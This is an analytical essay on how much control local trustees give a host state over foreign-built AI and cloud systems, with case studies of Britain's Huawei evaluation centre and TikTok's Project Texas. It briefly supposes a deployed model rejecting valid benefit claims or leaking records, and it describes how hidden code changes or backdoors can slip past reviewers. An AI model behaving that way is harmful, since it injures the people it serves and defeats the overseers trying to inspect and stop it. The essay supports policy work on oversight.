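# Local trustees for foreign-built AI and how much control they give a host state in a crisis

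## What a trustee arrangement is and what control would require

Many governments run part of their work on cloud computing and artificial intelligence built by foreign companies. They have few builders to choose from. The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A state that cannot build such a system but wants one can put a domestic company between itself and the builder. This company, called a trustee, is subject to the law of the host state (the country that uses the system) and holds data, encryption keys, code or operating rights so that the foreign supplier cannot act alone. A trustee that also runs the system day to day with its own staff is a local operator. The supplier usually continues to send updates and to answer to its own government.

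Suppose a welfare ministry sorts benefit claims with an AI model from an American supplier. A domestic company runs the model in a domestic data centre, and every engineer with access to the building is a citizen. In a crisis, what could the ministry do that it couldn't do if it bought the service directly from the supplier?

What control would require depends on what has gone wrong. The supplier may withdraw the service, either by its own choice or on its government's orders. The supplier's government may leave the service running but demand that the supplier hand over the ministry's data or change the system. Or the model itself may start rejecting valid claims or leaking records, and the ministry would have to stop it, perhaps against the supplier's advice.

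*C3A, ou la défiance méthodique*, an anonymous commentary from Souveraine.tech, describes an imagined first morning of a supplier's withdrawal in Berlin. An administration console stops responding and a login service refuses new sessions. The supplier's European engineers cannot help because they never held the signing keys for the production code. Programs already running on local machines keep running, but a licence check is due in 72 hours, and nobody in Europe could produce a patch if a serious flaw turned up that week. It is plausible that accounts would fail first, then licences, and that security would decay more slowly after that.

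European policy has focused mostly on providers withdrawing service and foreign authorities demanding access. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), a scheme for grading cloud providers in public tenders, covers whether a provider could keep operating "against requests to cease or suspend the service" and through what channels foreign authorities could compel access. It does not list the customer's own ability to stop a system that misbehaves. That omission is reasonable for file storage, but it is a gap for a model that helps decide who gets paid.

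### Cut-off and compelled disclosure

Pablo Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, separates two American powers that European politicians tend to conflate. The power to cut off, which rests mainly on sanctions and export-control law, lets the US government make a supplier stop providing a service or the updates it needs. The press calls this a "kill switch", and the government used it in June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two of its Claude models. The power to compel disclosure, under the CLOUD Act among other laws, lets the government make a supplier hand over data that the supplier can reach, wherever it is stored. Farrell and Newman made an earlier version of this distinction in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), arguing that states at the hubs of global networks can use them to gather information or to deny adversaries access.

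A defence against disclosure may not protect at all against a cut-off. A supplier can disclose readable data only if it has access to it, so if only the ministry holds the encryption key, an order to the supplier produces scrambled files. The service is still vulnerable to a cut-off if it needs chips, software, models, updates or support from the supplier's country. A company with European owners, European staff and flawless encryption may still need all of these.

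Contracts do not help much either, since a sanctions order overrides them. Microsoft has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations, and keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use. Chavez grants that such measures can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to contest it, but they cannot prevent it. Chavez, who has held policy posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, concludes that rules on who owns a provider are an incomplete answer, and that Europe can get the assurance it wants only if Washington binds itself. One can accept the distinction without accepting that conclusion.

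A company can withdraw a service without any government involvement. SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of Starlink, its satellite internet service, because it controlled the service and set the terms. Laws outside the United States can also lead to cut-offs. Sukumar (2025), in *Tech's 'Sovereignty Washing' in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South*, describes how Microsoft restricted the access of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, reportedly to comply with EU sanctions.

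Sukumar also describes a change in what customers want from a "sovereign cloud". When American providers began selling it around 2020, customers worried about privacy and the transfer of personal data across the Atlantic. By 2025, they worried that a supplier might cut off service. The providers have added features since, but storing data in Europe and employing staff there addressed the earlier worry and do little for a ministry whose supplier has left.

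### The four powers

"Control" is too loose a word to test an arrangement with. A host state may want any of four powers over a foreign-built system:

- to inspect it, which means examining the code, the model and the records closely enough to learn what the system does, and confirming that the copy in use is the copy examined;
- to constrain it, by limiting what it may reach and do while it runs, including which updates go in;
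- to shut it down, and have it stay down, without the supplier's help;
- to keep it running, safely, after the supplier has gone.

If the service is withdrawn, the host state needs the power to keep it running. If there is a demand for data, the host needs the power to constrain. If the demand is for a secret change, it also needs the power to inspect, because otherwise nobody on its side will notice the change. If the model misbehaves, the host needs the power to inspect it and shut it down.

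Shutting a system down is the easiest of these powers to exercise. Whoever controls the electricity can do it without understanding the software. Keeping a system running requires spare parts, code, ongoing repairs and people who know the system. A trustee may therefore be able to shut down a service but not restore it the same day. It may also run a system impeccably for years without knowing why the model answers as it does. Even a ministry that can shut a system down will hesitate if it has no substitute, since turning off a benefits model, for example, would leave staff to process the claims by hand.

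The products on sale show the same unevenness. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) sorts the large American cloud offers by who runs them. In Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, the supplier runs everything, but customers can keep their encryption keys elsewhere and revoke access at any time. This constrains Microsoft but gives nobody the means to carry on without it. In a partner-run cloud, a local operator manages administrative access, but the technology still comes from the supplier. A disconnected cloud has no network link to the supplier, so nobody can switch it off from abroad, but somebody still has to bring in repairs.

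The power to keep a service running also varies in how long it lasts. The Commission grades providers at "SEAL" levels from zero to four. At SEAL-2, according to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a service survives a break with the supplier of its underlying technology but loses updates and security patches. Without them, it slowly becomes unsafe. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee of continuity. The Commission set SEAL-2 as the minimum in its own tender for a EUR 180 million contract, which went to four providers in April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

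According to the summary in arc42's *C3A*, the April 2026 C3A criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) call for providers to keep the service running with connections to non-EU networks cut, and to test this every year. In a state of defence, the provider must also be able to hand the operation to the federal authorities, along with its materials and personnel. The criteria are not binding until a law or a tender adopts them. The Souveraine.tech commentator gives the planning horizon for disconnected operation as 90 days.

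Thomas Caspers, the BSI's vice-president, was less exact in *From Policy Debate to Practice* (2026), an interview by SAP, which sells sovereign clouds. He said a minimum level of operation must hold "over an extended period", even if the original provider drops out at short notice. But in heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*, he said nobody would be able to run offerings such as Amazon's European cloud "completely decoupled for years to come". The English wording leaves it unclear whether full decoupling is years away or whether a decoupled cloud would not last for years, but on either reading the state gets only a period of continued operation.

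### The layers of an AI service

An AI service is a stack of components that may be held by different companies in different countries. Chips are the bottom layer. A state that owns the chips in its racks can keep computing after the supplier leaves, but it may struggle to get more. Meinhardt and colleagues report that US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Chips also depend on firmware, embedded code that the manufacturer normally writes and repairs. The Commission's top grade, SEAL-4, allows no critical dependency outside the EU, but Commission officials now concede that the level is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on others for chips and hardware.

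Whoever holds the data centre controls physical access, the power supply and the network connection. They can stop the system or cut the supplier's remote connection to it, but holding the data centre gives them no insight into the software.

Cloud software divides the machines among users and stores the users' files. A trustee with only the finished program can run it until a licence lapses or a flaw appears. The trustee can make repairs if it also has the source code, the tools to build the program and engineers who know the code. Source code stored in a vault is much less useful without those engineers.

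Accounts determine who may log in and give instructions, so whoever administers them can lock out the supplier's staff or the ministry's. Encryption keys determine who can read the data, so whoever holds them can make stored data unreadable to everyone else. Under C3A, customers who rent machines or software platforms manage their keys outside the provider's systems or have an equivalent safeguard. For finished applications, the BSI makes this an additional criterion. An ordinary AI model has to read a claim unencrypted to assess it, so a ministry that withholds the key from the machine keeps the data secret but cannot use the model to assess claims.

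Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. They are stored in files, and anyone with a usable copy and suitable chips and software can run the model without asking the supplier. This makes weights among the most valuable things a trustee could hold in case the supplier cuts off access, but suppliers of closed models have strong commercial reasons to keep them. Weights are less useful for inspection because nobody can read them as an engineer reads source code. The trustee can test the model repeatedly and may still not know why it behaves as it does.

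With an open-weight model, the supplier publishes the weights for anyone to download. A government can block the next release, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. For the same reason, the host state can shut the model down only on machines it can reach. With a closed model, the supplier keeps the weights and users reach the model only as a service. OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme for governments, offers local hosting and adaptation to local languages, but Meinhardt and colleagues point out that it provides no way to inspect or modify the underlying system. Zhipu AI markets Chinese models to foreign governments together with hardware on the governments' own premises, and CSET regards the hosts as still dependent on Chinese technology despite the local hosting.

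Confidential computing is an attempt to let one party's machine work on another party's secrets without exposing them. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a cable, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever administers the machine may then be able to read it. Chips with this feature decrypt data only inside a protected area that the administrator cannot enter. The hardware first produces a signed record of the code it has loaded, and the owner of the secret checks this record, a step known as attestation, before releasing the key. The strength of attestation depends largely on who does it. In its summary of the BSI's cloud-security catalogue, KolTEQ, a vendor, lists grades from weak, where the provider manages attestation, to very strong, where the customer verifies it in a fully trusted environment. Chavez judges that the technique is closing the gap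 for running models but is not yet a complete answer, especially for large-scale training.

Confidential computing can hide the ministry's claims from the supplier, but it can also hide the supplier's weights from the trustee. The files may sit in the trustee's own building while the supplier releases the key each time the model starts. Such a trustee can shut the model down but may then be unable to restart it.

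Updates can undo arrangements at every other software layer. An update replaces code or weights, so whoever ships it can rewrite a system that the trustee inspected the month before. A trustee that can hold back and examine updates can constrain the supplier, but each patch it refuses may leave a known flaw open. Writing its own patches would avoid this problem, and the Commission grades providers on whether they can do so without non-EU vendors. A bidder's overall SEAL level is the lowest it earns on any objective. That seems the right way to score a stack, since excellent control of keys does not make up for being unable to repair the software.

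### Six questions for any arrangement

Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions, and CSET uses the term "partial sovereignty". These descriptions are fair, but a minister in a crisis needs to know which part of sovereignty the state has. The answers to six questions show which part that is.

1. Who holds the keys? This covers the keys that make data readable, the accounts that give access, and any key the model needs in order to start.
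2. Who holds the weights or the code, and is it a copy they could actually run?
3. Who ships the updates, and can anyone in the host state examine them, refuse them or write their own?
4. Whom can a foreign government compel by law? The trustee may have a foreign parent, or business abroad that exposes it to foreign orders.
5. Who may order a stop, and whose staff would carry it out?
6. How long does the system last alone? The answer is worth more if somebody has disconnected the system and timed it.

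## Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

For about a decade Britain could inspect the technology of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment, in unusual depth, but it had little direct power to act on what it found. Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major network upgrade at BT, the country's largest telephone company. Contracts with Vodafone, EE, O2 and others followed. In 2010 Huawei and the government agreed how to manage the risk from its equipment, and that November the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

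The centre examined base stations and broadband equipment, not AI. But its overseers published their findings almost every year from 2015 to 2021, so outsiders can see what the host state gained from years of privileged access to a supplier's code.

### A laboratory that belonged to the supplier

Huawei owned, ran and paid for the centre that was supposed to check it, which made the centre an odd trustee. The safeguard was the staff. Nearly all of them needed Developed Vetting, the security clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold, and the managing director in the early years had spent 40 years at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015), the staff had ordinary duties to their employer but a "primary obligation" to meet GCHQ's requirements.

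Few people had both the skills and the security clearance the centre needed. Between April and December 2015 it received 359 applications and made 12 offers, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*. Nine candidates accepted, but one withdrew before starting. The centre never had many more than 40 staff.

In 2013 a parliamentary committee called for an urgent review of the centre's effectiveness. The review led to the Oversight Board, which began work in early 2014. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired the board, from 2016 as chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the public and industry. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and civil servants and executives from BT and Vodafone also had seats. The board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could make the decision.

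The centre could ask Huawei's headquarters for source code, due in 30 days, and hardware, due in 12 weeks. The NCSC alone decided which products mattered to national security, and its engineers could visit Huawei's development sites in China and run searches on live systems there.

The centre's independence still relied on Huawei's cooperation. Huawei issued the letter that gave the centre's director authority to spend and hire. The letter expired in December 2020 and Huawei was late in replacing it, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. In the same year a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice, and six of nine hardware deliveries arrived late, though the board judged that the delays had done no operational harm. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found no major concerns, but its remit excluded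 the technical work and the question of whether the whole model was appropriate.

Neither the centre nor the board could stop anyone buying or using Huawei equipment. The board had no remit even to influence the operators' purchases. One operator installed a Huawei system for handling text messages despite problems the centre had found, expecting to upgrade to a version that the centre would evaluate. It had not upgraded by the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. The NCSC believed that in an extreme case it could direct Huawei's repair of equipment already in Britain, but Huawei's engineers would still have had to do the work. The arrangement did not prepare Britain to maintain the equipment alone.

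### From source code to the machine in the field

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. The centre started with the source code and was supposed to end with proof about the binary.

The centre, the NCSC and the operators first agreed which products to examine. They ranked equipment by the damage a flaw could do and by how easily an attacker could reach it, so base stations received much of the attention. Huawei's headquarters then sent the source code and the hardware.

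Most examinations were "product evaluations", in which analysts tested a single product, largely with automated tools. The tools searched the code for dangerous patterns and sent the equipment malformed messages to see whether it crashed. In a "solution evaluation", which took much longer, analysts reproduced part of an operator's network in the laboratory, using the operator's real settings where possible, and looked for ways to attack it. In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and three solution evaluations.

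From 2012 the centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. It could delay giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw so that the British side had time to protect itself, and it did so in 2019.

All this work concerned the code that Huawei had sent to Banbury. Establishing binary equivalence would have shown that the equipment in the field ran software built from that code. Suppose a base station's login program has a line that admits anyone whose password matches the stored one. A reviewer in Banbury reads the program and correctly finds nothing wrong. An engineer in Shenzhen then compiles a different copy, with an extra line that admits anyone who types "maintenance". If British networks run that copy, the reviewer's finding doesn't apply to the program in use.

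The reviewer can catch the substitution by compiling the approved source code in Banbury and comparing the result with the binary on the base station, but only if the same source code reliably produces the same binary. If the compiler writes the time of day into the file and arranges the instructions differently depending on the machine's settings, two builds of the approved code may differ in thousands of places. The reviewer then cannot tell which difference, if any, comes from the extra line.

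The board wanted binaries that were equivalent but not necessarily identical, with any differences easy to explain. It also warned that equivalence would not be evidence of quality, because a compiler translates bad code as accurately as good code.

Huawei's build process fell well short of this. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the computers that compiled the products contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools did not reliably produce the same output twice. The centre could not recreate many of these build set-ups in Banbury. The poor build process also meant that nobody could be confident that a flaw fixed in one version was gone from the others.

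An even more basic problem in the early years was that the centre did not have all of Huawei's code, so it could not show binary equivalence when it first tried in 2011. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the parts relevant to features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017. The selection may have been innocent, but it meant that Huawei chose which code the centre reviewed for its first six years or so.

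Oracle later took on a similar review of TikTok's code, but this kind of review does not work on an AI model's weights.

### The board's verdicts from 2015 to 2021

In its first verdict, in 2015, the board found that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". It repeated this finding in 2016, while noting that Huawei's code was improving but remained below good industry practice. GCHQ thought the early work on binary equivalence was promising. The board's third report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), gave the same overall verdict.

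These early verdicts now look too generous given the evidence available at the time. The 2017 report had already described the missing source code and Huawei's inability to build a product consistently, and a year later the board acknowledged that these problems limited any assurance it could give.

In 2018 the board changed its assessment and offered "only limited assurance". By then Huawei had resent the source code, three months ahead of schedule, and each new package contained more code than the one it replaced. Engineers from Huawei and the centre had worked on four pilot products and rebuilt one of them consistently. No operator had yet installed that version, and a year later none had been able to, because it depended on other software versions that the British networks did not have.

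The board had also learned that many Huawei products contained another company's operating system. Mainstream support for that system would end in 2020, years before Huawei planned to retire some of the products. The Strategist's *Huawei* (2018), a commentary for Australian readers, said the report would not reassure anyone worried about Huawei's part in Australia's 5G network.

The 2019 report gave the clearest picture of the engineering. The centre had compared how two versions of Huawei's software for a 4G base station used OpenSSL, a free code library that many programs use to encrypt connections. The later version was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. A well-run product would normally keep one current copy of OpenSSL, so that engineers can fix a flaw in one place. The older version contained 70 full copies of four OpenSSL releases and 304 partial copies of 14 releases. The newer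 version had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still seemed to contain code vulnerable to 10 publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The centre also counted the program's calls to functions that move data in memory. Some of these functions are unsafe because they do not check whether the data fits into the space reserved for it. If the data is too long, it overwrites whatever is stored next to it, which an attacker can sometimes use to take over the machine. The counts come from a single circuit board that handled messages from outside the network, so the analysts expected its programming to be especially careful.

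| What the function does | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a block of memory | over 5,000 | over 600 | about 11% |
| Copies a piece of text | over 1,400 | over 400 | about 22% |
| Assembles formatted text | over 2,000 | almost 200 | about 9% |

Huawei's own rules prohibited the unsafe functions, but in some places programmers had kept the name of a safe function and redefined it so that the compiler would insert the unsafe one. The call looked harmless in the source code, and a reviewer would find the unsafe function only by examining the binary or reading the definitions closely. The Oversight Board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

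In both 2019 and 2020 the board reported that the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. The agency considered them failures of basic engineering that many kinds of attacker could exploit. This judgement covered only the flaws the centre had found. The centre had verified so few builds that it could not guarantee that no one had planted a flaw that it had missed.

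Huawei accepted the criticism. Its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* called the findings "vital input" and pointed to a company-wide programme to improve its software engineering, with an initial budget of US$2 billion. The board was unimpressed because Huawei had not yet specified what the money would pay for. The board had already asked for a credible plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. Huawei had failed to provide one in October 2018 and, given four more weeks, made no substantive progress.

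The 2020 report, which covered 2019, described some improvement. The centre had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds, and Huawei promised to provide it for all officially released network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But Huawei was achieving it through a special project for Britain rather than as a routine result of its build process, so the NCSC doubted that it would last. Britain's four operators were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one separately.

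In 2019 the centre also found critical flaws in the equipment that connects customers' broadband lines, and operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but its fix included a new command that could switch off other protective checks. The NCSC knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws in Britain.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices* summarised the 2020 report as concluding that all the perceived risks were manageable. In the report, however, the board gave only limited assurance that the risks could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term.

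By the 2021 report, Huawei had dealt with every vulnerability the centre reported during 2020 and had rewritten some of the faulty broadband code. The board praised this progress but found "no overall improvement" towards the quality of engineering the NCSC expected. The NCSC hoped to offer better assurance, mainly because Parliament was about to pass a telecoms security law.

### The American chip rule and the removal order

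None of these verdicts led ministers to remove Huawei. In January 2020, after two reports that gave only limited assurance, the government let the company stay in British networks. It barred Huawei from the most sensitive core of the network, capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent, and made the centre's continued work a condition of staying.

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It also listed Huawei's British subsidiary, which included the centre. The restrictions therefore also applied to the inspectors, and some of their testing tools arrived late or not at all. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list but still belonged indirectly to Huawei. The Oversight Board described this as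 the only way to keep the centre going.

A further US export restriction in May 2020 ended the British arrangement as ministers had conceived it. The foreign-produced direct product rule applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. The US government changed it to cover chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made using American software or machinery. Advanced chip factories everywhere relied on such tools, so Huawei could no longer count on getting its own chips made and would have to redesign its products around other components.

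This was a problem for the Banbury centre because it knew the old products. It had begun examining modified equipment in late 2019 and had found that it would need to do much more work on hardware to reach the same level of confidence. That could limit how many products it could examine, and so how many Britain could use. After the May rule, the NCSC worried that it could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some products, and it advised operators to stop buying them.

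On 14 July 2020 Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms, announced that operators must stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The United States had cut Huawei off from its own suppliers, and Britain lost confidence in its inspections of Huawei equipment as a result. The United States had sent no order to Britain or its operators. A state would miss this kind of exposure if it asked only which government can compel its supplier.

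The announcement was not legally binding. Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in November 2021, and in October 2022 ministers used it to issue legal directions to 35 operators. The directions confirmed the 2027 deadline for 5G and required operators to remove Huawei from the network core by the end of 2023. BT missed the core deadline for a small share of its traffic. Dowden had told Parliament in 2020 that the government's decisions on Huawei that year would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT estimated its own cost at about £500 million.

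The final deadline is seven and a half years after the announcement. Britain could have switched the equipment off far sooner, but millions of people would have lost their phone service. An orderly shutdown therefore takes as long as installing a substitute.

The effort to remove the outdated operating system shows how slowly problems are fixed even when the supplier cooperates. It ran on a very large number of circuit boards across the country, and engineers often had to visit them in person. By the end of 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the circuit boards. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, while 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life. That left a quarter still to do about two and a half years after the oversight board publicly raised the problem.

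Operators still need patches from Huawei while they remove its equipment. The board warned in 2020 that the American listing had probably made it harder for Huawei to get support for the old operating system, so a decision in Washington could leave Britain short of fixes. Replacing an AI service in a few data centres would take fewer site visits, but a ministry would still have to keep the old model safe until a replacement was ready.

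### Whether the centre worked

In 2019 and again in 2020, the NCSC described the discovery of the defects as a sign of "the model working properly". A good deal of evidence supports this view. In 2018 alone, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, who would otherwise have run much of the same equipment knowing less about it. Its work also let the NCSC identify specific problems and press Huawei to fix them, as it did with the broadband equipment. However, the NCSC was not a neutral judge, because its chief executive chaired the board, and it approved the centre's work plan and assessed the centre's competence.

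The first argument against the centre is that the same complaints lasted for years. British officials first demanded proper control over Huawei's code and build tools in 2010. In 2016 the centre reported many of the remaining failures, and Huawei rejected the findings. By 2019 the problems clearly persisted across the company's product lines. The Oversight Board noted that Huawei had made similarly strong commitments since 2012 without any discernible improvement. Ten years of inspection did not make the equipment trustworthy in the long term, if that was the purpose.

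Huawei usually repaired specific flaws that the British side found in equipment used in Britain, though sometimes slowly or badly. When the British side asked it to change how it developed software for the whole world, Huawei made promises and partial improvements. Britain was one customer among many, and an inspector with a few dozen staff had no obvious way to make a global supplier reorganise itself. A host state inspecting a large foreign AI company should probably also expect local fixes to be much easier to obtain than changes to how the company builds its models.

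The laboratory seems to have done its job well once it had the full code. The weakness was that a bad verdict had no automatic consequences. Operators could keep buying, and ministers could keep accepting limited assurance, as they did in January 2020. The 2021 Act gave ministers the power to restrict a supplier's equipment by legal direction, 16 months after they decided to remove Huawei from 5G.

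## TikTok's Project Texas and the 2026 joint venture

In 2022 TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, began building Project Texas, the fullest attempt so far to put a foreign machine-learning system under a domestic trustee. Oracle, an American cloud-computing company, would host the app in the United States, examine its code, decide which versions could run and hold the means to switch the service off. The plan was probably named after Oracle's home state. Britain's Huawei evaluation centre, by contrast, could read a supplier's code but could not block it.

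TikTok's recommendation algorithm decides what each viewer sees next. It gathers a pool of candidate videos, scores them with machine-learning models and ranks them by their likely appeal to that viewer, according to the appeals court opinion reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix*. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company in Beijing, wrote the original code, and a global team that includes engineers in China continually develops it. American officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain data on the app's 170 million American users or use the algorithm to quietly promote some videos and suppress others.

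The negotiations took place through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. In August 2020 CFIUS concluded that TikTok could not sufficiently reduce the risks, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell. The government put the order on hold while the two sides looked for an alternative.

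### How Project Texas divided the work

In July 2022 TikTok created an American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), for the staff who handled American users' data, worked on the underlying systems or moderated content. Perault and Sacks (2023) described the plan in *Project Texas* after a briefing by TikTok executives. (TikTok has funded the research centre that Perault directed.) Only US citizens and green-card holders could work for USDS, and the government could veto any of them. TikTok would nominate an independent board, CFIUS would review the nominees, and the board would report to CFIUS instead of ByteDance.

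Oracle would host the American service and run "gateways" that let only CFIUS-approved data enter or leave its cloud. In CyberScoop's *Inside TikTok's proposal to address US national security concerns*, Pellaeon Lin, a researcher at Citizen Lab in Toronto, said it would still be technically possible to get around the gateways and expected "a game of cat and mouse".

ByteDance's engineers would keep writing the software. They would place the source code in a "transparency center", a secure site where Oracle and a second inspector could read it without taking a copy away. Oracle would compile the approved code, add a digital signature without which the software could not run, and deliver the finished app to Apple's and Google's stores. Having Oracle compile the code was a large improvement on the British arrangement, in which Banbury spent years trying to show that Huawei's binaries matched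 the code it had read.

Outside firms would check that TikTok had deleted old American data from its own servers, assess its cybersecurity and audit its compliance every year. TikTok, like Huawei, would pay for its own supervision. It expected to spend $1.5 billion to set up USDS and $700 million to $1 billion a year to run it.

### The draft agreement of August 2022

On 23 August 2022 TikTok submitted a draft National Security Agreement of about 90 pages. It barred "restricted persons" from access, including the Chinese government, companies based in China, anyone living or working there, and companies that any of these owned. The trustee, USDS, belonged to TikTok and ultimately to ByteDance, so the draft made its independence a term of the contract by declaring that USDS was neither a restricted person nor an affiliate of ByteDance.

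The draft treated almost everything TikTok knew about an American user as "protected data", even after somebody had removed the names or added the figures together. It then allowed several kinds of data to leave:

- data that professional creators chose to share to promote their work;
- listed engineering and business measurements, and the data needed to connect American users with users abroad;
- records of purchases through the app, provided TikTok had told the buyer that they might go abroad;
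- scrambled versions of usernames, phone numbers and email addresses, used to send people to the American service;
- anything else that the government's monitoring agencies approved.

Public posts could leave as well. Suppose a woman in Ohio watched 40 videos, commented on one and bought a lamp. Her viewing history had to stay in Oracle's cloud, but ByteDance could receive the comment and, for a year, the record of the purchase. After that, only USDS could keep the purchase record, unless somebody still needed it to complete the transaction. The exceptions had ordinary commercial reasons, but because of them the gateways had to separate permitted data from forbidden data instead of blocking everything.

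Under the draft agreement, federal agencies could examine TikTok's American premises, records and servers with little or no notice, according to Reason's *U.S. Emulates Communist China in New TikTok Draft Agreement*, which summarizes Forbes's reporting. They could also order audits at the company's expense, veto the hiring of USDS executives and block changes to the app's privacy and moderation policies. Reason's title raises the serious objection that a government able to veto a platform's moderation rules gains influence over what its own citizens may say there, whether or not the veto limits China's influence.

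The draft also let the government order a "temporary stop". TikTok called this a "shut-down option" for "specified acts of noncompliance", and the Dayton Daily News account called it a "kill switch". CFIUS could separately fine a company that broke a security agreement up to $250,000 per violation or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

The stop was of limited use because it was tied to breaches of the agreement. Somebody had to detect a breach first, and an algorithm could start promoting harmful videos without anyone breaking a term. A host state would want the right to stop a foreign-built AI model because of how it behaves, without having to prove that the supplier did anything wrong.

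### Two billion lines of code

American agencies disagreed about the draft. A letter from the House Armed Services Committee cites press reports that the Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, was open to it, while the Defense and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies wanted ByteDance to sell. TikTok's lawyers said substantive negotiations stopped after the company submitted the draft.

David Newman, a senior national-security official at the Justice Department, gave the government's reasons in a declaration, also in the *Joint Appendix*. TikTok had said its source code contained about two billion lines, and Oracle had estimated that it would need three years to review them. Outside experts had told CyberScoop that the code might exceed one million lines.

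To finish in three years, or about 750 working days, Oracle would have had to review almost 2.7 million lines of code a day. A careful human reviewer might manage 400 lines an hour, or 2.4 million lines in three years of eight-hour days, so reading everything once would occupy more than 800 people. Oracle must have expected automated tools to do most of the review, and such tools find known kinds of mistake much more reliably than they find a deliberate change disguised as normal code.

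ByteDance would also have kept changing the code during the review. At the appeals court hearing in September 2024, the government's lawyer said the company changed it 1,000 times a day. At that rate, it would have made about 1.1 million changes over three years, and some of the code would have been replaced by the time reviewers finished their first pass.

Reviewing only the changes is a much smaller job. If an average change touched 50 lines, reviewers would face 50,000 lines a day, which 16 people could read at the same 400 lines an hour. This supports Oracle's gate, since a trustee that signs every release can concentrate on what is new. But a reviewer may not be able to understand a change without older code that nobody has read. Suppose an engineer cuts the weight of one category of video from 1.0 to 0.2. The reviewer sees a routine change to one number. She would have to trace how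 other parts of the system assign videos to that category to learn that it contains most videos about Hong Kong.

The algorithm's behaviour can also change without anyone editing the code, because its models keep learning from what people watch. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute asked CyberScoop how anyone could assess the reliability of something that is "always changing by definition".

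The government doubted that either it or Oracle would detect a breach. It said the agreement would depend on trusting ByteDance to comply, and it did not trust ByteDance. It also objected that some American data would still reach China and that ByteDance's executives would still direct much of the American business.

The government stressed that TikTok's code was 40 times as large as Windows, but size alone is not a reason to distrust software. Hardly any of Microsoft's customers have read the Windows code either. They rely on the company having strong reasons not to sabotage its own product. American officials thought Chinese law could override such reasons at ByteDance. A reviewer would then have to find something that a skilled author had tried to hide, which is harder in two billion lines of code.

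### Project Texas in operation

TikTok built much of Project Texas without waiting for a signed agreement. *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024), which relies on information from the company, reports that by May 2024 TikTok had spent more than $2 billion and USDS had grown from about 700 employees to more than 2,000. Every American user was on a version of the app running in Oracle's cloud. USDS staff released all software updates, and any training that used protected American data took place inside that cloud. Oracle could stop all data flows, which would make the app unusable in the United States.

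The missing parts were mostly those that would have made the trustee answer to the host state. USDS had no independent board, because the government had not approved TikTok's nominees. No official had agreed to receive Oracle's warnings. There was no compliance monitor or annual auditor, because there was no agreement for them to monitor. TikTok also had not finished deleting old American data from its foreign servers. The switch worked, but the government had no contractual right to order Oracle to use it.

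Press reports suggested that the boundary did not fully block ByteDance's access to American users' data. BuzzFeed reported in 2022 that ByteDance employees in China had repeatedly opened non-public data on these users. Forbes then found that employees had used internal data to track journalists covering the company, and ByteDance confirmed that they had accessed the journalists' data. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* says that TikTok treated these incidents as violations of its policies, while critics saw them as evidence that the American business still depended on its parent.

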